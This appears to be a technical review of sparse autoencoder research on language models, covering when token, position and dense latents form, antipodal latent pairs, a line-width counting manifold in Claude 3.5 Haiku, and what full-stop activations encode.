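In *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, Refinetti and Goldt (2022) studied networks that have one hidden layer, like an SAE, but fewer hidden units than inputs. They derived equations for how such a network learns principal components, which are the directions, at right angles to each other, along which the data vary most. The network learns each component at a speed that depends on the component's variance, so it learns them one after another. In a simulation with three hidden units, the error plateaued, dropped suddenly and plateaued again. Each plateau matched the lowest error possible with a given number of components.

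This theory fits well with the loss-saving formula. A property that holds for a fraction p of tokens and adds a component of length a has a variance of p(1 − p)a² along its direction. When p is small, this is almost exactly pa², the loss that one latent saves when there is no penalty. In the earlier example, the variance is 0.96 for the comma and 0.10 for the stronger topic. If these two directions were principal components, the network would learn the comma's direction roughly ten times as fast.

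The theory applies only partly to SAEs. Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 numbers and therefore at most 768 principal components, but Bloom's dictionaries have 24,576 latents. A leading component of real activations probably mixes several frequent properties. Even in the theory, the hidden units cover the leading components jointly, and no single unit has to match one. Refinetti and Goldt also assume inputs with a bell-shaped distribution and use no sparsity penalty, whereas an SAE relies on features that are absent from most tokens. As an SAE trains, its reconstruction probably still captures the high-variance parts of an activation first, but it is an open question whether a latent for commas forms before one for contracts.

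A simpler argument is based on how often a feature occurs in training. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that small artificial networks learn rare features more slowly because they get fewer examples of them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, considers a similar assumption for SAEs, that a feature must occur some fixed number of times before a latent can form for it.

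Suppose a latent needs 10,000 examples of its feature to form (an invented figure). A latent for commas, at one token in 25, would form after 250,000 tokens, and one for a topic that covers one token in 1,000 would form after 10 million. Bloom trained each dictionary on 300 million tokens, so both would form in the first few percent of training. A word that occurs once in a million tokens would need 10 billion tokens, so it would never get a latent. On this account, the order of learning matters much more for rare features than it does between commas and common topics.

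The closest data come from Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained separate autoencoders on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens, so they compared finished runs and not stages of a single run. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run, but the latents themselves were very different. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Google's Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents at 5 million tokens had a strict one-to-one match in the 500-million-token dictionary. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. (A perfect match is not the right standard, because runs that differ only in their random starting weights also produce many different latents.)

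If low-level latents form first, most of that 2% should respond to common tokens, but Ghosh and colleagues don't sort the matches by type. Another of their tests gives some reason for doubt. They measured how well a single latent can detect a given concept, and autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens did about as well as those trained on 500 million. Some latents that track concepts must therefore form early too, unless the scores come mostly from latents that respond to telltale words.

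The same study also changed the mix of training activations while keeping the language model fixed. A random sample roughly preserves how often each token occurs. When the researchers instead picked activations that were far apart from each other, reconstruction got worse, but automated labels scored higher in 79% of comparisons. This is consistent with frequent tokens shaping what a dictionary learns, but the evidence is weak because a latent can have an accurate label without being semantic, and the selection also favoured unusually long activation vectors.

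Dooms and Wilhelm gave an autoencoder a table with a ready-made vector for each token, so that its latents had less need to reconstruct tokens. It reached the final scores of an ordinary autoencoder 6 to 10 times faster. An ordinary autoencoder apparently spends much of its training on tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a simple order in which it learns tokens quickly and then topics.

### As dictionaries grow

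At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, single-token latents appear at larger dictionary sizes than the latents for groups of tokens, which Dooms and Wilhelm saw in medium-sized dictionaries. A likely reason is that when latents are scarce, one that covers a direction shared by many tokens usually reduces the loss more than one that covers a single token, unless that token is extremely common.

A latent shared by many tokens can still be low-level, such as one that fires on every digit or every determiner. The GPT-2 result is therefore about the shift from groups of tokens to individual tokens, and is little evidence of when latents for topics appear.

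The result does not hold in the 512-latent dictionary for Anthropic's one-layer model, where many latents already respond to single tokens. Activations in a one-layer model have been through only one round of attention, which may be why even such a small dictionary has latents for individual tokens.

Templeton and colleagues measured how large a dictionary must be before a particular concept gets a latent. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet and looked for latents for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). For each concept, they gave the model a prompt that ended with the concept's name and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote a label for each latent, and a human rater judged whether any label was specifically about the concept.

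They then counted how often each name occurs in text similar to the training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live latents (those that fired at least once in 10 million tokens). The last column below applies that rule.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share that never fired | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance of a latent |
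|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | just under 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | just under 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | just under 1 in 12 million |

By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, even though Sonnet can list them all.

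This is good evidence that frequent features appear before rare ones, but much weaker evidence that low-level features appear before semantic ones. Templeton and colleagues chose concepts that a single word can express and did not compare them with punctuation or grammar. The dictionaries' training text was also very similar to Sonnet's, so frequency might matter because of what Sonnet learned rather than how the autoencoder trains. A dictionary can also capture a concept without having a separate latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

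If all 24,576 latents in one of Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 small were live, the rule implies that tokens more common than about 1 in 25,000 should have their own latents. Under Zipf's law, in which the nth most common token occurs about 1/n as often as the most common one, roughly 2,200 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would be that common. Their latents would make up 9% of the dictionary, far below the 9 in 21 (43%) that Dooms and Wilhelm found by hand. A sample of 21 is tiny, and the rule may not carry over between models. The gap could also arise if very common tokens had several latents each, or if token components were longer than those of other features.

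Larger dictionaries add latents by splitting existing ones and by covering new subjects. A single latent for San Francisco in the smallest Sonnet dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, while a group of latents for earthquakes has no counterpart in the smallest. If most of the added latents come from splitting, as Michaud and colleagues fear, rare features could stay missing even in much larger dictionaries. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) raises the same concern about specialist subjects that are rare in general text.

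### How a token latent takes over from a general one

A new token latent can also take over cases from an older, more general latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) studies this effect, called absorption.

Suppose every determiner adds a component of length 2 in a direction g, and the word "the" adds another of length 3 in a direction t, at right angles to g. If the latent for "the" turns to point along 2g + 3t, it can reconstruct the whole activation by itself, with the same saving as the merged latent for a comma in a contract.

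The determiner latent must then not activate on "the". If its encoder weights are g − ⅔t, for example, its score on "the" is 2 − ⅔ × 3 = 0, while its score on "a" or "every" is still 2. It looks like a general determiner latent but misses the most common determiner, so anyone who used it to check whether a sentence contains a determiner would often be wrong.

Absorption requires a latent for the specific case, so it is more likely in a larger dictionary. In this example, the general latent appears first and covers every determiner until the dictionary has room for a "the" latent, which then replaces it in some cases. The same could happen to a semantic feature if a latent for "recipe" replaced a latent for food in some contexts.

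More training data does not seem to reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found no consistent fall between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and the autoencoders trained on less data often scored better. That makes sense if absorption lowers the loss, because further training then would not tend to remove it.

### From the first layer to the last

Within a finished language model, single-token latents do seem to appear early. The evidence that they are concentrated in layer 0, the lowest, comes from 3.5 million latents in *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, report what appears to be a fuller version of the same study, with 3.9 million latents in six models. For each latent, they took the 20 tokens with the strongest activations and applied three tests:

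- The highest activation must exceed the second highest by at least 30% of its own value.
- At least 60% of the 20 tokens must be the same word, ignoring capitals and spacing.
- The token must be a complete word with a space before it.

In GPT-2 small, 364 latents passed, and 91% of them were in layer 0.

The layer-0 dictionary for GPT-2 small uses the residual stream before any attention, when the vector contains only the token and its position, so no latent there can track a topic. Single-token latents should therefore be at least as common here as in any other layer. Surprisingly, only about 332 of the 24,576 latents (1.35%) passed, even though surface form determines all of them.

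The tests partly explain this. Commas and full stops usually have no space before them, so the third test excludes most punctuation along with fragments of words. Without that test, the count rises from 364 to 4,227. If one token can fill several of the 20 places, as the second test requires, the first test would oddly reject a latent that fired equally strongly on every instance of its token, because its two highest values would be the same. The count ranged from 148 to 7,171 across the thresholds that Cho and colleagues tried.

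They give the share for GPT-2 small as 1.48%, but they calculated this by dividing the count from all 12 layers, 364, by the size of one layer's dictionary. As a share of the latents in all 12 layers, 364 is 0.12%.

Single-token latents are much less concentrated in layer 0 in Google's Gemma models, where they spread over layers 0 to 4. Part of the difference may be due to naming, since the Gemma dictionaries for layer 0 use the residual stream after that layer. In both GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, the dictionary changes most between layers 0 and 1. About 87% of GPT-2's layer-0 latents have no close match in layer 1, while only 16% of its layer-1 latents have no close match in layer 2.

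Cho and colleagues also report that the share of single-token latents falls with model size, from 1.48% in GPT-2 small to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. But the dictionaries for the larger models are also smaller relative to the activations, with 32 latents per activation dimension in GPT-2 small, about 7 in Gemma-2-2B and fewer than 5 in Gemma-2-9B. They also find that wider dictionaries have more single-token latents, so dictionary size could explain some of the drop. This weakens the case for expecting few single-token latents in a large model.

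About two thirds of the single-token latents respond to tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, so the most common tokens are not the ones that most often get such latents. Very common words may have several latents for different contexts, none of which would pass a test for a single dominant token, and rare words may share latents with other words.

### Tokens return in the later layers

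A second method in the same study identifies latents whose decoder direction points towards the embedding of one token. It selects at most 1% of the latents in each layer, so it cannot show which layers have the most of these latents. But it selected between 51 and 157 in each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, so latents tied to one token are not confined to the early layers.

The role of these latents changes with depth. When Cho and colleagues removed them one at a time, the model usually became less likely to output the corresponding token. In Gemma-2-2B, this effect was 13 to 30 times as strong in the last quarter of the layers as in the first quarter. Removing early latents disturbed the later layers more.

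*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the weights alone. Latents in early layers specialise in recognising the token the model has just read, while those in late layers specialise in predicting the next one. The share of latents that promote a coherent set of output tokens, by the paper's test, rises from near zero in the first layers to over half at the last. A late latent that promotes "the" as the next token is still about a token, but one that is not yet in the text.

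Descriptions of what activates latents become more abstract in deeper layers. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe latents in a small formal language instead of ordinary English. The language has separate codes for an exact string ("color"), the forms of a word ("color", "colors", "coloring") and a category of meaning ("red", "blue"). These codes can be combined or restricted to a context. This lets researchers measure how abstract the descriptions are without judging each one by eye.

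Boggust and colleagues described 1,000 latents per layer in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. Early layers had more descriptions with a single code, while later layers needed more codes and used more categories of meaning. Every layer had a mixture, and the proportions changed gradually. Some of the added length may come from latents that respond to unrelated things. Boggust and colleagues show that such a latent produces a long list of alternatives, which would count as complexity even though it has nothing to do with abstraction.

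Latents that respond to several languages provide another check, because they cannot depend on one spelling. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 languages in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. It examines latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in at least one language. Latents shared by nine or more languages were most common in the early to middle layers. The 540 latents specific to one language were mostly in the middle to late layers.

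To explain this, the researchers propose that the early layers turn words and grammar into representations that do not depend on the language, the middle layers work with these, and the late layers turn the result back into words in the right language. If so, surface form would matter in both the early and late layers. Two of their English latents from the last layer fit this account. One label lists numbers, dates, conjunctions and punctuation, and the other lists filler words, pronouns and auxiliary verbs.

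However, a latent that fires in almost every English example must respond to something that almost every example contains, and punctuation and function words are the obvious candidates at any depth. The study's selection rule therefore makes low-level labels likely. The study also used the output of each layer's feed-forward part, which the layer adds to the residual stream. That output may have a different mix of features from the stream itself.

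### During the language model's own training

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, followed latents through the training of Pythia-410M, an open model with published checkpoints. Their method, SAE-Track, trains an autoencoder for each checkpoint, starting from the weights of the previous checkpoint's autoencoder. Each latent keeps its number from one checkpoint to the next, so they could track what it responded to over time. Their main results come from layer 4.

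They call a feature token-level if it mostly activates on one token, such as "century", and concept-level if it activates on several related tokens, such as "authentication" and "getRole()" for user authentication. The concept-level class is broad enough to include "arrive" and "arrives", which most people would call two forms of a word rather than a concept.

Token-level features were present at the first checkpoint, before any training. Most other latents looked like noise then. Concept-level features formed gradually as the noise diminished, and both kinds of feature became stable towards the end. In a sample of 256 latents, some kept the same token throughout, some moved to a new token or concept, and some went from noise to something recognisable.

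Starting each autoencoder from the previous checkpoint's could create some of this continuity, since a latent that already responds to "century" is more likely to respond to it at the next checkpoint. Xu and colleagues compared their autoencoders with conventionally trained ones, found similar behaviour and concluded that the method does not produce the convergence by itself.

They also devised a numerical measure of how well formed a feature is. For each latent, they took the 25 examples that activate it most strongly at the *final* checkpoint. They then went back to each earlier checkpoint t and computed

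M(t) = average similarity among the activations for those examples − average similarity among random activations

Here similarity is cosine similarity. Token-level features had high values from the start, while concept-level features began low and rose.

The high starting values follow almost directly from the definition. Suppose the activation in an untrained model were just the token's random initial vector. Twenty-five occurrences of "century" would then have identical activations, and M would be about 1. Twenty-five different words about authentication would have nearly unrelated activations, and M would be about 0. If 13 of the examples were "arrive" and 12 were "arrives", 144 of the 300 possible pairs would match, and M would be about 0.48. Xu and colleagues found that features for forms of a word do fall between the other two kinds. Activations in a real untrained model also include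 some context, so the actual values are less extreme.

The model cannot have learned the token-level features at checkpoint 0. Distinct tokens already have distinct vectors before training, and an autoencoder can pick them out. Low-level features do come first in this sense, but the result does not show which low-level features a model has to learn, such as word classes or common phrases, or when it learns them.

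The rise of the concept-level curves is more informative, because the definition doesn't require activations for different words on one theme to become more alike. The rise was smooth for most features, and the researchers report the same general pattern in models with 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The directions of the latents kept changing after their labels had settled, and became fully stable only late in training. A latent for "century" can therefore keep its label while its direction changes considerably.

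## How do dictionaries represent position?

Position latents depend on where a token stands in the text, paragraph, sentence or line, whereas most of the latents discussed so far depend on which token the model has just read. In most activations, position is mixed with everything else the model has computed, but not in the input to GPT-2 small.

### A vector for the token and a vector for its place

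Before its first layer, GPT-2 small adds two learned vectors:

x = x_tok + x_pos

x_tok depends only on the token, and x_pos only on how many tokens come before it. Bloom trained his layer-0 dictionary on the sums x_tok + x_pos, using texts of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so only about 6.4 million different sums are possible, and a researcher can run them all through the dictionary instead of relying on a sample of text.

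If the dictionary keeps the two vectors apart, the strength of each latent i should have the form

f_i(x_tok + x_pos) = g_i(x_tok) + h_i(x_pos)

where either g_i or h_i is zero for every input. The latents come close to this, with almost no overlap between those for tokens and those for positions.

A simple score picks out the position latents. It averages a latent's strength over the whole vocabulary at each position, then takes the highest of these averages:

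score_i = max over positions of (mean over tokens of f_i)

Suppose one latent fires at strength 10 on a single token, and another fires at strength 2 on every token at position 40. The token latent scores 10/50,257, or about 0.0002, while the position latent scores 2. The score's weakness is that a latent for a huge class of tokens, such as all those that begin with a space, would also score high. However, plots of the high-scoring latents show that their strength rises and falls with position and hardly varies from token to token.

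Only about 50 of the 24,576 latents respond to position in this way. The first few positions each have at least one latent of their own, but later positions share latents, so most position latents cover a range. This may be because the position vectors are more spread out at the start of a text, while later neighbours point in almost the same direction. If the cosine between two neighbours is 0.95, the earlier formula for overlapping directions implies that a separate latent for the second would save less than 10% of what it would save if the two were at right angles.

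Fifty latents are only 0.2% of the dictionary, but each position is covered by at least one of them, so position takes up part of the reconstruction at every token. Position latents are also useful often enough to justify including them in the dictionary. One position in 128 accounts for 0.8% of the training tokens, and a range of five accounts for about 4%, the same share as the comma in the earlier invented example.

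### Failure beyond the training length

Bloom trained the dictionary on texts of 128 tokens, but GPT-2 can process 1,024 at once. Beyond token 128, the reconstruction error becomes much larger than it would be if the dictionary returned a random vector of about the right length.

Part of the problem is that the dictionary has no latents for later positions. The existing position latents fire instead, in patterns that fit much earlier positions. Token latents also misfire. One that should fire on arrows such as "->" also fires on the fragment "leep" late in a text.

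Training adjusted the encoder so that the first 128 position vectors would not activate the arrow latent, but it never covered position 500, whose vector may happen to overlap with the latent's encoder weights. Anyone who labels latents from long passages could therefore see "leep" among the examples and conclude that the latent responds to unrelated things. Further training on a modest number of longer texts might fix this.

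Many newer models do not add a position vector at all. They use rotary position encoding, which acts inside attention. To decide how much to attend to an earlier token, an attention head compares a query vector q from the current token with a key vector k from the earlier one. Rotary encoding first rotates each of them by an angle that depends on its position. If R_m is the rotation for position m, then

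(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_{n−m} k)

so the comparison depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Nothing new enters the residual stream at position 129, and dictionaries for the Pythia models, which use rotary encoding, do not seem to have the same problem with long texts.

### Distance from the start of a text, paragraph or sentence

A model that receives no position vector can still compute position and store it in the residual stream. Google's Gemma 2 2B uses rotary encoding, which adds no position vector, but its dictionaries contain many position latents. They turned up in research on dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens.

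Gao and colleagues had already seen such latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They trained dictionaries with various settings on texts of 64 tokens and examined the densest latents by hand. The same two latents were always the densest. One fires more towards the end of the text and is active on about 40% of tokens. The other fires more towards the beginning, though not on the first token, and is active on about 35%. Both are much broader than the position latents at layer 0, but Gao and colleagues could have missed narrow ones because they looked only at the densest latents.

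Gao and colleagues found that the third densest latent always activates on the first token, usually at a strength between 14.6 and 14.8. It activates much more weakly on other tokens, where they found no pattern. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's activation vector is more than ten times as long as those of other tokens. Earlier research explains this by proposing that attention heads attend to the first token when they have no useful information to retrieve. That would also fit the finding that replacing the real activation with the dictionary's reconstruction harms the model's predictions more at the first token than at other positions, even though the relative reconstruction error there is very small.

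For Gemma 2 2B, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* uses a statistical test instead of inspection by hand. The researchers used public dictionaries for the residual stream, one per layer, each with about 16,000 latents. These dictionaries use JumpReLU, an activation function that sets a latent to zero unless its score passes a learned threshold. On 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each, the researchers measured how far every activation extends along each dense latent's decoder direction. They measured this instead of the latent's strength because the direction might carry information about position even where the latent's score is below the threshold.

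They then compared the measurements with three distances:

- from the start of the text
- from the last newline, as a stand-in for the start of the paragraph
- from the last full stop, as a stand-in for the start of the sentence

They made the comparison with Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value with its rank. It is 1 for a relationship that always rises, −1 for one that always falls, and near 0 when there is no overall trend. They counted a latent as a position latent if its correlation with one of the distances was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

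Latents for sentences and paragraphs are prominent before layer 10, consistent with the general shift from surface form to meaning across layers, while latents for distance from the start of the text appear throughout the model. One paragraph latent at layer 5 hardly reacted when the researchers inserted extra newlines for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks rather than just newline characters. A sentence latent at the same layer fires at the start of sentences but also fires strongly on topic sentences, so distance from the start of the sentence does not fully describe it.

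A correlation of 0.4 is modest, accounting for only 16% of the variation in the ranks. With about five million tokens, it cannot be due to chance, but other properties of text could produce it. For instance, capitalised words are common at the start of a sentence, so a latent for capital letters would correlate with the distance from the last full stop without tracking position. The researchers chose the threshold because groups of latents stood out from the rest, and examples confirmed that these latents behave as described. Sentence latents were harder to distinguish from paragraph latents because full stops and newlines tend to occur together.

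The test also misses some kinds of position latent. If a latent fires only between tokens 300 and 500, its activation rises and then falls with position, so the rank correlation could be close to zero. The latent might not be dense either. Most of the position latents in GPT-2's layer 0 would fail the test for the same reasons, so the study does not count all position latents in Gemma.

### Why many dense latents come in opposite pairs

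Most of the densest latents have a partner with nearly opposite encoder weights and a nearly opposite decoder direction. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* calls these antipodal pairs. To find them, the researchers compared each latent with every other latent and kept the highest value of

cos(e_i, e_j) × cos(d_i, d_j)

where e stands for a latent's encoder weights and d for its decoder direction. For a nearly opposite pair, both cosines are close to −1, so the product is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would score just as highly, but the researchers found none. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and for both TopK and JumpReLU.

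The reason is probably that a latent's strength cannot be negative. Suppose a model stores position along one direction u, with values that rise evenly from −3 at the start of the text to 3 at the end. A latent along u can reconstruct only the second half, so the dictionary needs another latent along −u for the first half. Each is then active on about half of all tokens.

A single latent could replace the pair if the decoder's constant b_dec included −3u, because the latent could then run from 0 to 6. However, it would be active almost everywhere, with an average strength of 3, compared with an average total of 1.5 for the pair, so an L1 penalty would be twice as large. A penalty on the *number* of active latents favours the pair less strongly, though the pair allows both latents to stay off near the middle, where leaving out the position component adds little error.

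Gao and colleagues found latents for early and late positions that seem to point in opposite directions, but they do not report the angle between the two. They report that the first-token latent always seems to have an opposite, as does a dense latent for repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chess moves.

### What other dense latents respond to

The Gemma study sorts dense latents into five further types:

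- **Context-binding latents** fire on long stretches of text in the middle layers, and what they stand for changes from one document to the next. One antipodal pair separates facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another.
- **Nullspace latents** lie along directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Some of them affect how confident the prediction is.
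- **Alphabet latents** make the next token more or less likely to begin with a particular letter.
- **Meaningful-word latents** follow the difference between words such as nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs and the remaining tokens, mostly function words and punctuation.
- **PCA latents** reconstruct the direction along which activations vary most. The researchers could not interpret them.

Layer 25, the last layer, has 21 dense alphabet latents, which make up 20% of all dense latents there. This implies that the layer's dictionary has about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of its total. Each dense latent is active on at least a tenth of all tokens, so an average token activates at least ten of them. A random sample of latents from the dictionary would include very few dense ones, even though they contribute to every reconstruction.

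Across all layers, the study accounts for fewer than half of the dense latents, and its interpretation of the context-binding type is uncertain. When the researchers pushed the model along one of these context-binding directions, a judge model could usually match the result to examples from the same document, with only 2% to 5% of cases unclear. With examples from other documents, 53% to 80% were unclear. These results fit a latent whose meaning depends on the document, but also one that represents an abstract property nobody has managed to describe.

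### Are dense latents artefacts of training?

Gao and colleagues criticised only some of their densest latents, although a latent that fires on 40% of tokens looks like a failure in a method built on sparsity. In the opposite pairs among their ten densest latents, the less dense member always seemed uninterpretable. They suspected that it existed only to cancel out unwanted firing by its partner, and called this a symptom of failed optimisation. They did not say the same of the latents for early and late positions.

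The settings affect how many dense latents appear. When Gao and colleagues allowed 512 active latents for activations of 768 numbers, training produced many dense ones, and the latents became noticeably harder to interpret. With that many active latents, an autoencoder can benefit from reconstructing the directions of greatest variation directly, whether or not they correspond to separate features.

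A penalty on the number of active latents does not prevent this. The average number of active latents per token is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so one latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents that each fire on one token in 1,000. Training will keep the dense latent if it reduces the error more than those 500 would together.

Penalizing frequency itself removes most of the dense latents and makes reconstruction slightly worse. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a penalty of this kind for Google's Gemma 3 dictionaries. A commenter on the post *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objects that frequent latents might together span a part of the activation that the model really does use all the time. In that case, breaking them into rarer latents could take the dictionary further from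 the model's own features, even if the new latents scored better on interpretability.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* addresses this dispute with a removal experiment. The researchers trained a TopK autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span, which is the set of all linear combinations of their directions. They removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

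After the researchers removed the dense subspace, the new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents. In the control, dense latents appeared much as before. In a separate check, the number of dense latents levelled off early in training, so longer training does not get rid of them.

This is strong evidence that the dense latents come from a specific part of the activations. If an autoencoder produced a fixed number of dense latents regardless of its input, new ones should have formed in the remaining space.

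It is weaker evidence that this part consists of dense *features*. The control matched the number of deleted latents but not how much of the activation they reconstruct, which can differ enormously. By the earlier formula pa², a latent that fires at strength 5 on 30% of tokens accounts for 7.5, while one that fires at the same strength on one token in 1,000 accounts for only 0.025. Deleting the dense subspace therefore probably removed most of the large, common variation, and with it any benefit from learning a dense latent. The result would be the same if that variation came from many rarer features with similar directions. The researchers suspect that some dense latents are noisy combinations of such features.

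The experiment also provides little evidence about sentence and paragraph latents, because those are prominent before layer 10 and the removal was at layer 25. Nullspace latents alone make up 40% of the dense latents at that layer.

Even if the subspace is real, its individual latents may be partly arbitrary. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, found that autoencoders with different random starting weights learn the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. Suppose two quantities, such as distance from the start of the sentence and distance from the start of the paragraph, lie along perpendicular directions u and v. Latents along u and v can reconstruct them, but so can latents along u + v and u − v, with latents in the opposite directions for negative values. If both quantities are present on nearly every token, two latents are active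 either way.

If only one of the two properties is present, a dictionary with latents along u and v needs one active latent, while a dictionary whose latents mix u and v needs two. Sparsity therefore favours the first dictionary when the properties are rare, but does little to favour either when both properties are always present. A dense latent confidently labelled as, for example, "distance from the start of the sentence" may be a mixture that another training run would have divided differently.

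Dense low-level latents also appear in transcoders, a different kind of dictionary. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of certain parts of the model instead of rebuilding its own input. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the ten densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents and found plausible explanations for six, including content words, newlines, commas and places where a sentence could end.

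Anthropic's researchers were surprised that such broad latents survived in so large a dictionary, where they might have been expected to split into narrower ones. The researchers found no sign of antipodal pairs, even between a latent for likely sentence endings and one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end. Opposite pairs may therefore reflect how an SAE reconstructs activations, while dense low-level latents are more general. The researchers presented these results as preliminary.

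### Many latents along one curve

The Gemma study's test for position latents relies on correlations, so none of this shows that a model uses them. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence by examining how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, as in old emails and court rulings. The model has to keep track of how many characters the current line already contains, even though it receives tokens rather than characters.

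The researchers took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then averaged each latent's strength at each character count. Their dictionary was a crosscoder, which is related to the SAE but reconstructs several layers at once, and it had 10 million latents. For ten of these, the average strength rose and then fell smoothly as the count increased. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Latents that fire later in the line cover wider ranges, and two latents are active at once for most counts.

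These ten latents are parts of a single structure. The researchers computed the average activation for each of the 150 character counts and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages. Within those dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve, with neighbouring counts next to each other. The ten latents point to places along the curve, and combining two or three neighbouring latents closely approximates the points between them.

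If the model stores the count as an angle on a circle, a weighted sum can be highest at an intermediate count such as 40. If the model stored the count along one direction, the sum could only grow or shrink as the count increased. Suppose each count has an angle θ, and a latent's encoder computes cos(θ − θ₀) − 0.8, with negative values set to zero. The latent then fires only within about 37 degrees of θ₀. Ten such latents, spaced 36 degrees apart, would cover the circle, with two active at almost every point.

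The same idea may explain the position latents at GPT-2's input, although the real curve is more complicated than a circle. Before ReLU, each latent's score roughly follows a sine wave across positions, and only one peak rises above zero within the first 128 tokens. Michaud and colleagues found a similar division into arcs when they used artificial circles.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether Haiku uses the curve. Deleting the subspace that contains it harmed predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. In another test, they took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for a different one, changing only the six dimensions. This altered whether the model started a new line. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), an informal attempt to replicate part of the study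 on open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, reports a disagreement with Anthropic's findings, so the details may vary between models.

The model compares the current character count with the width of earlier lines, which lies on a curve of its own. Some attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a particular offset, and the match is strongest when a certain number of characters remain. The model then combines its estimate of the remaining space with the length of the next word. A reader could not learn this mechanism from ten accurate labels such as "35 to 55 characters into the line", because none describes the curve that the heads rotate. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of piecing such fragments together a "complexity tax".

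## Does a latent that fires on punctuation encode only punctuation?

A latent can represent something other than the token it fires on. A latent that fires at full stops may mark the full stop, but it may also encode information about the sentence that just ended. The layer-8 comma latent in GPT-2 small, which seems to respond to British prose, is a likely example.

Punctuation is a useful place for a model to store such information. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the final full stop is the first token where the whole sentence is available.

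### What a full stop contains

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how much of a sentence can be recovered from its full stop. They took the full stop's activation at five layers in each of seven language models and trained a separate six-layer transformer to write out the preceding sentence from that one vector. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it succeeded every time, in every model and at every layer. When the grammar was more varied, it usually reproduced more than half of the sentences word for word.

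The perfect scores include the first layer of each model, where the full stop has been through only one round of attention. That is apparently enough to copy a few words into its activation, so a sentence can be recoverable even if the model hasn't built a summary of it for later use.

The activation also has to record who did what. A plain sum of word vectors would be the same for "The spy helped the poet" and "The poet helped the spy". McCoy and colleagues approximate the activation x with a formula that ties each word to a role:

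x ≈ W(spy ⊗ subject + helped ⊗ verb + poet ⊗ object) + b

Each word and each role has a learned vector, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b then convert the result to the size of an activation. When the decoder received this approximation instead of the real activation, it still wrote out every simple sentence correctly. For the varied sentences, roles based on a word's place, counted from both ends of the sentence, worked much better than roles based on syntax. The full stop therefore seems to hold mainly word order, and less grammatical structure.

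Other tokens besides full stops also have this property. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained networks to rebuild the preceding text from a single token's activations, using stories, textbooks and similar material, and tested them on Wikipedia articles. Determiners and punctuation gave the best results, and nouns were among the worst, perhaps because a noun's activation has to carry more information about the noun itself.

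In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained sparse autoencoders only on activations at full stops, taken from the last layer of three language models. The sentences had the form "the actor will see the chef". They then scored the latents against pairings of a word and a role, such as "actor" as subject. The score is the probability that a latent fires more strongly when the pairing is present than when it is absent, so chance is 50%. TopK autoencoders scored between 94% and 98%.

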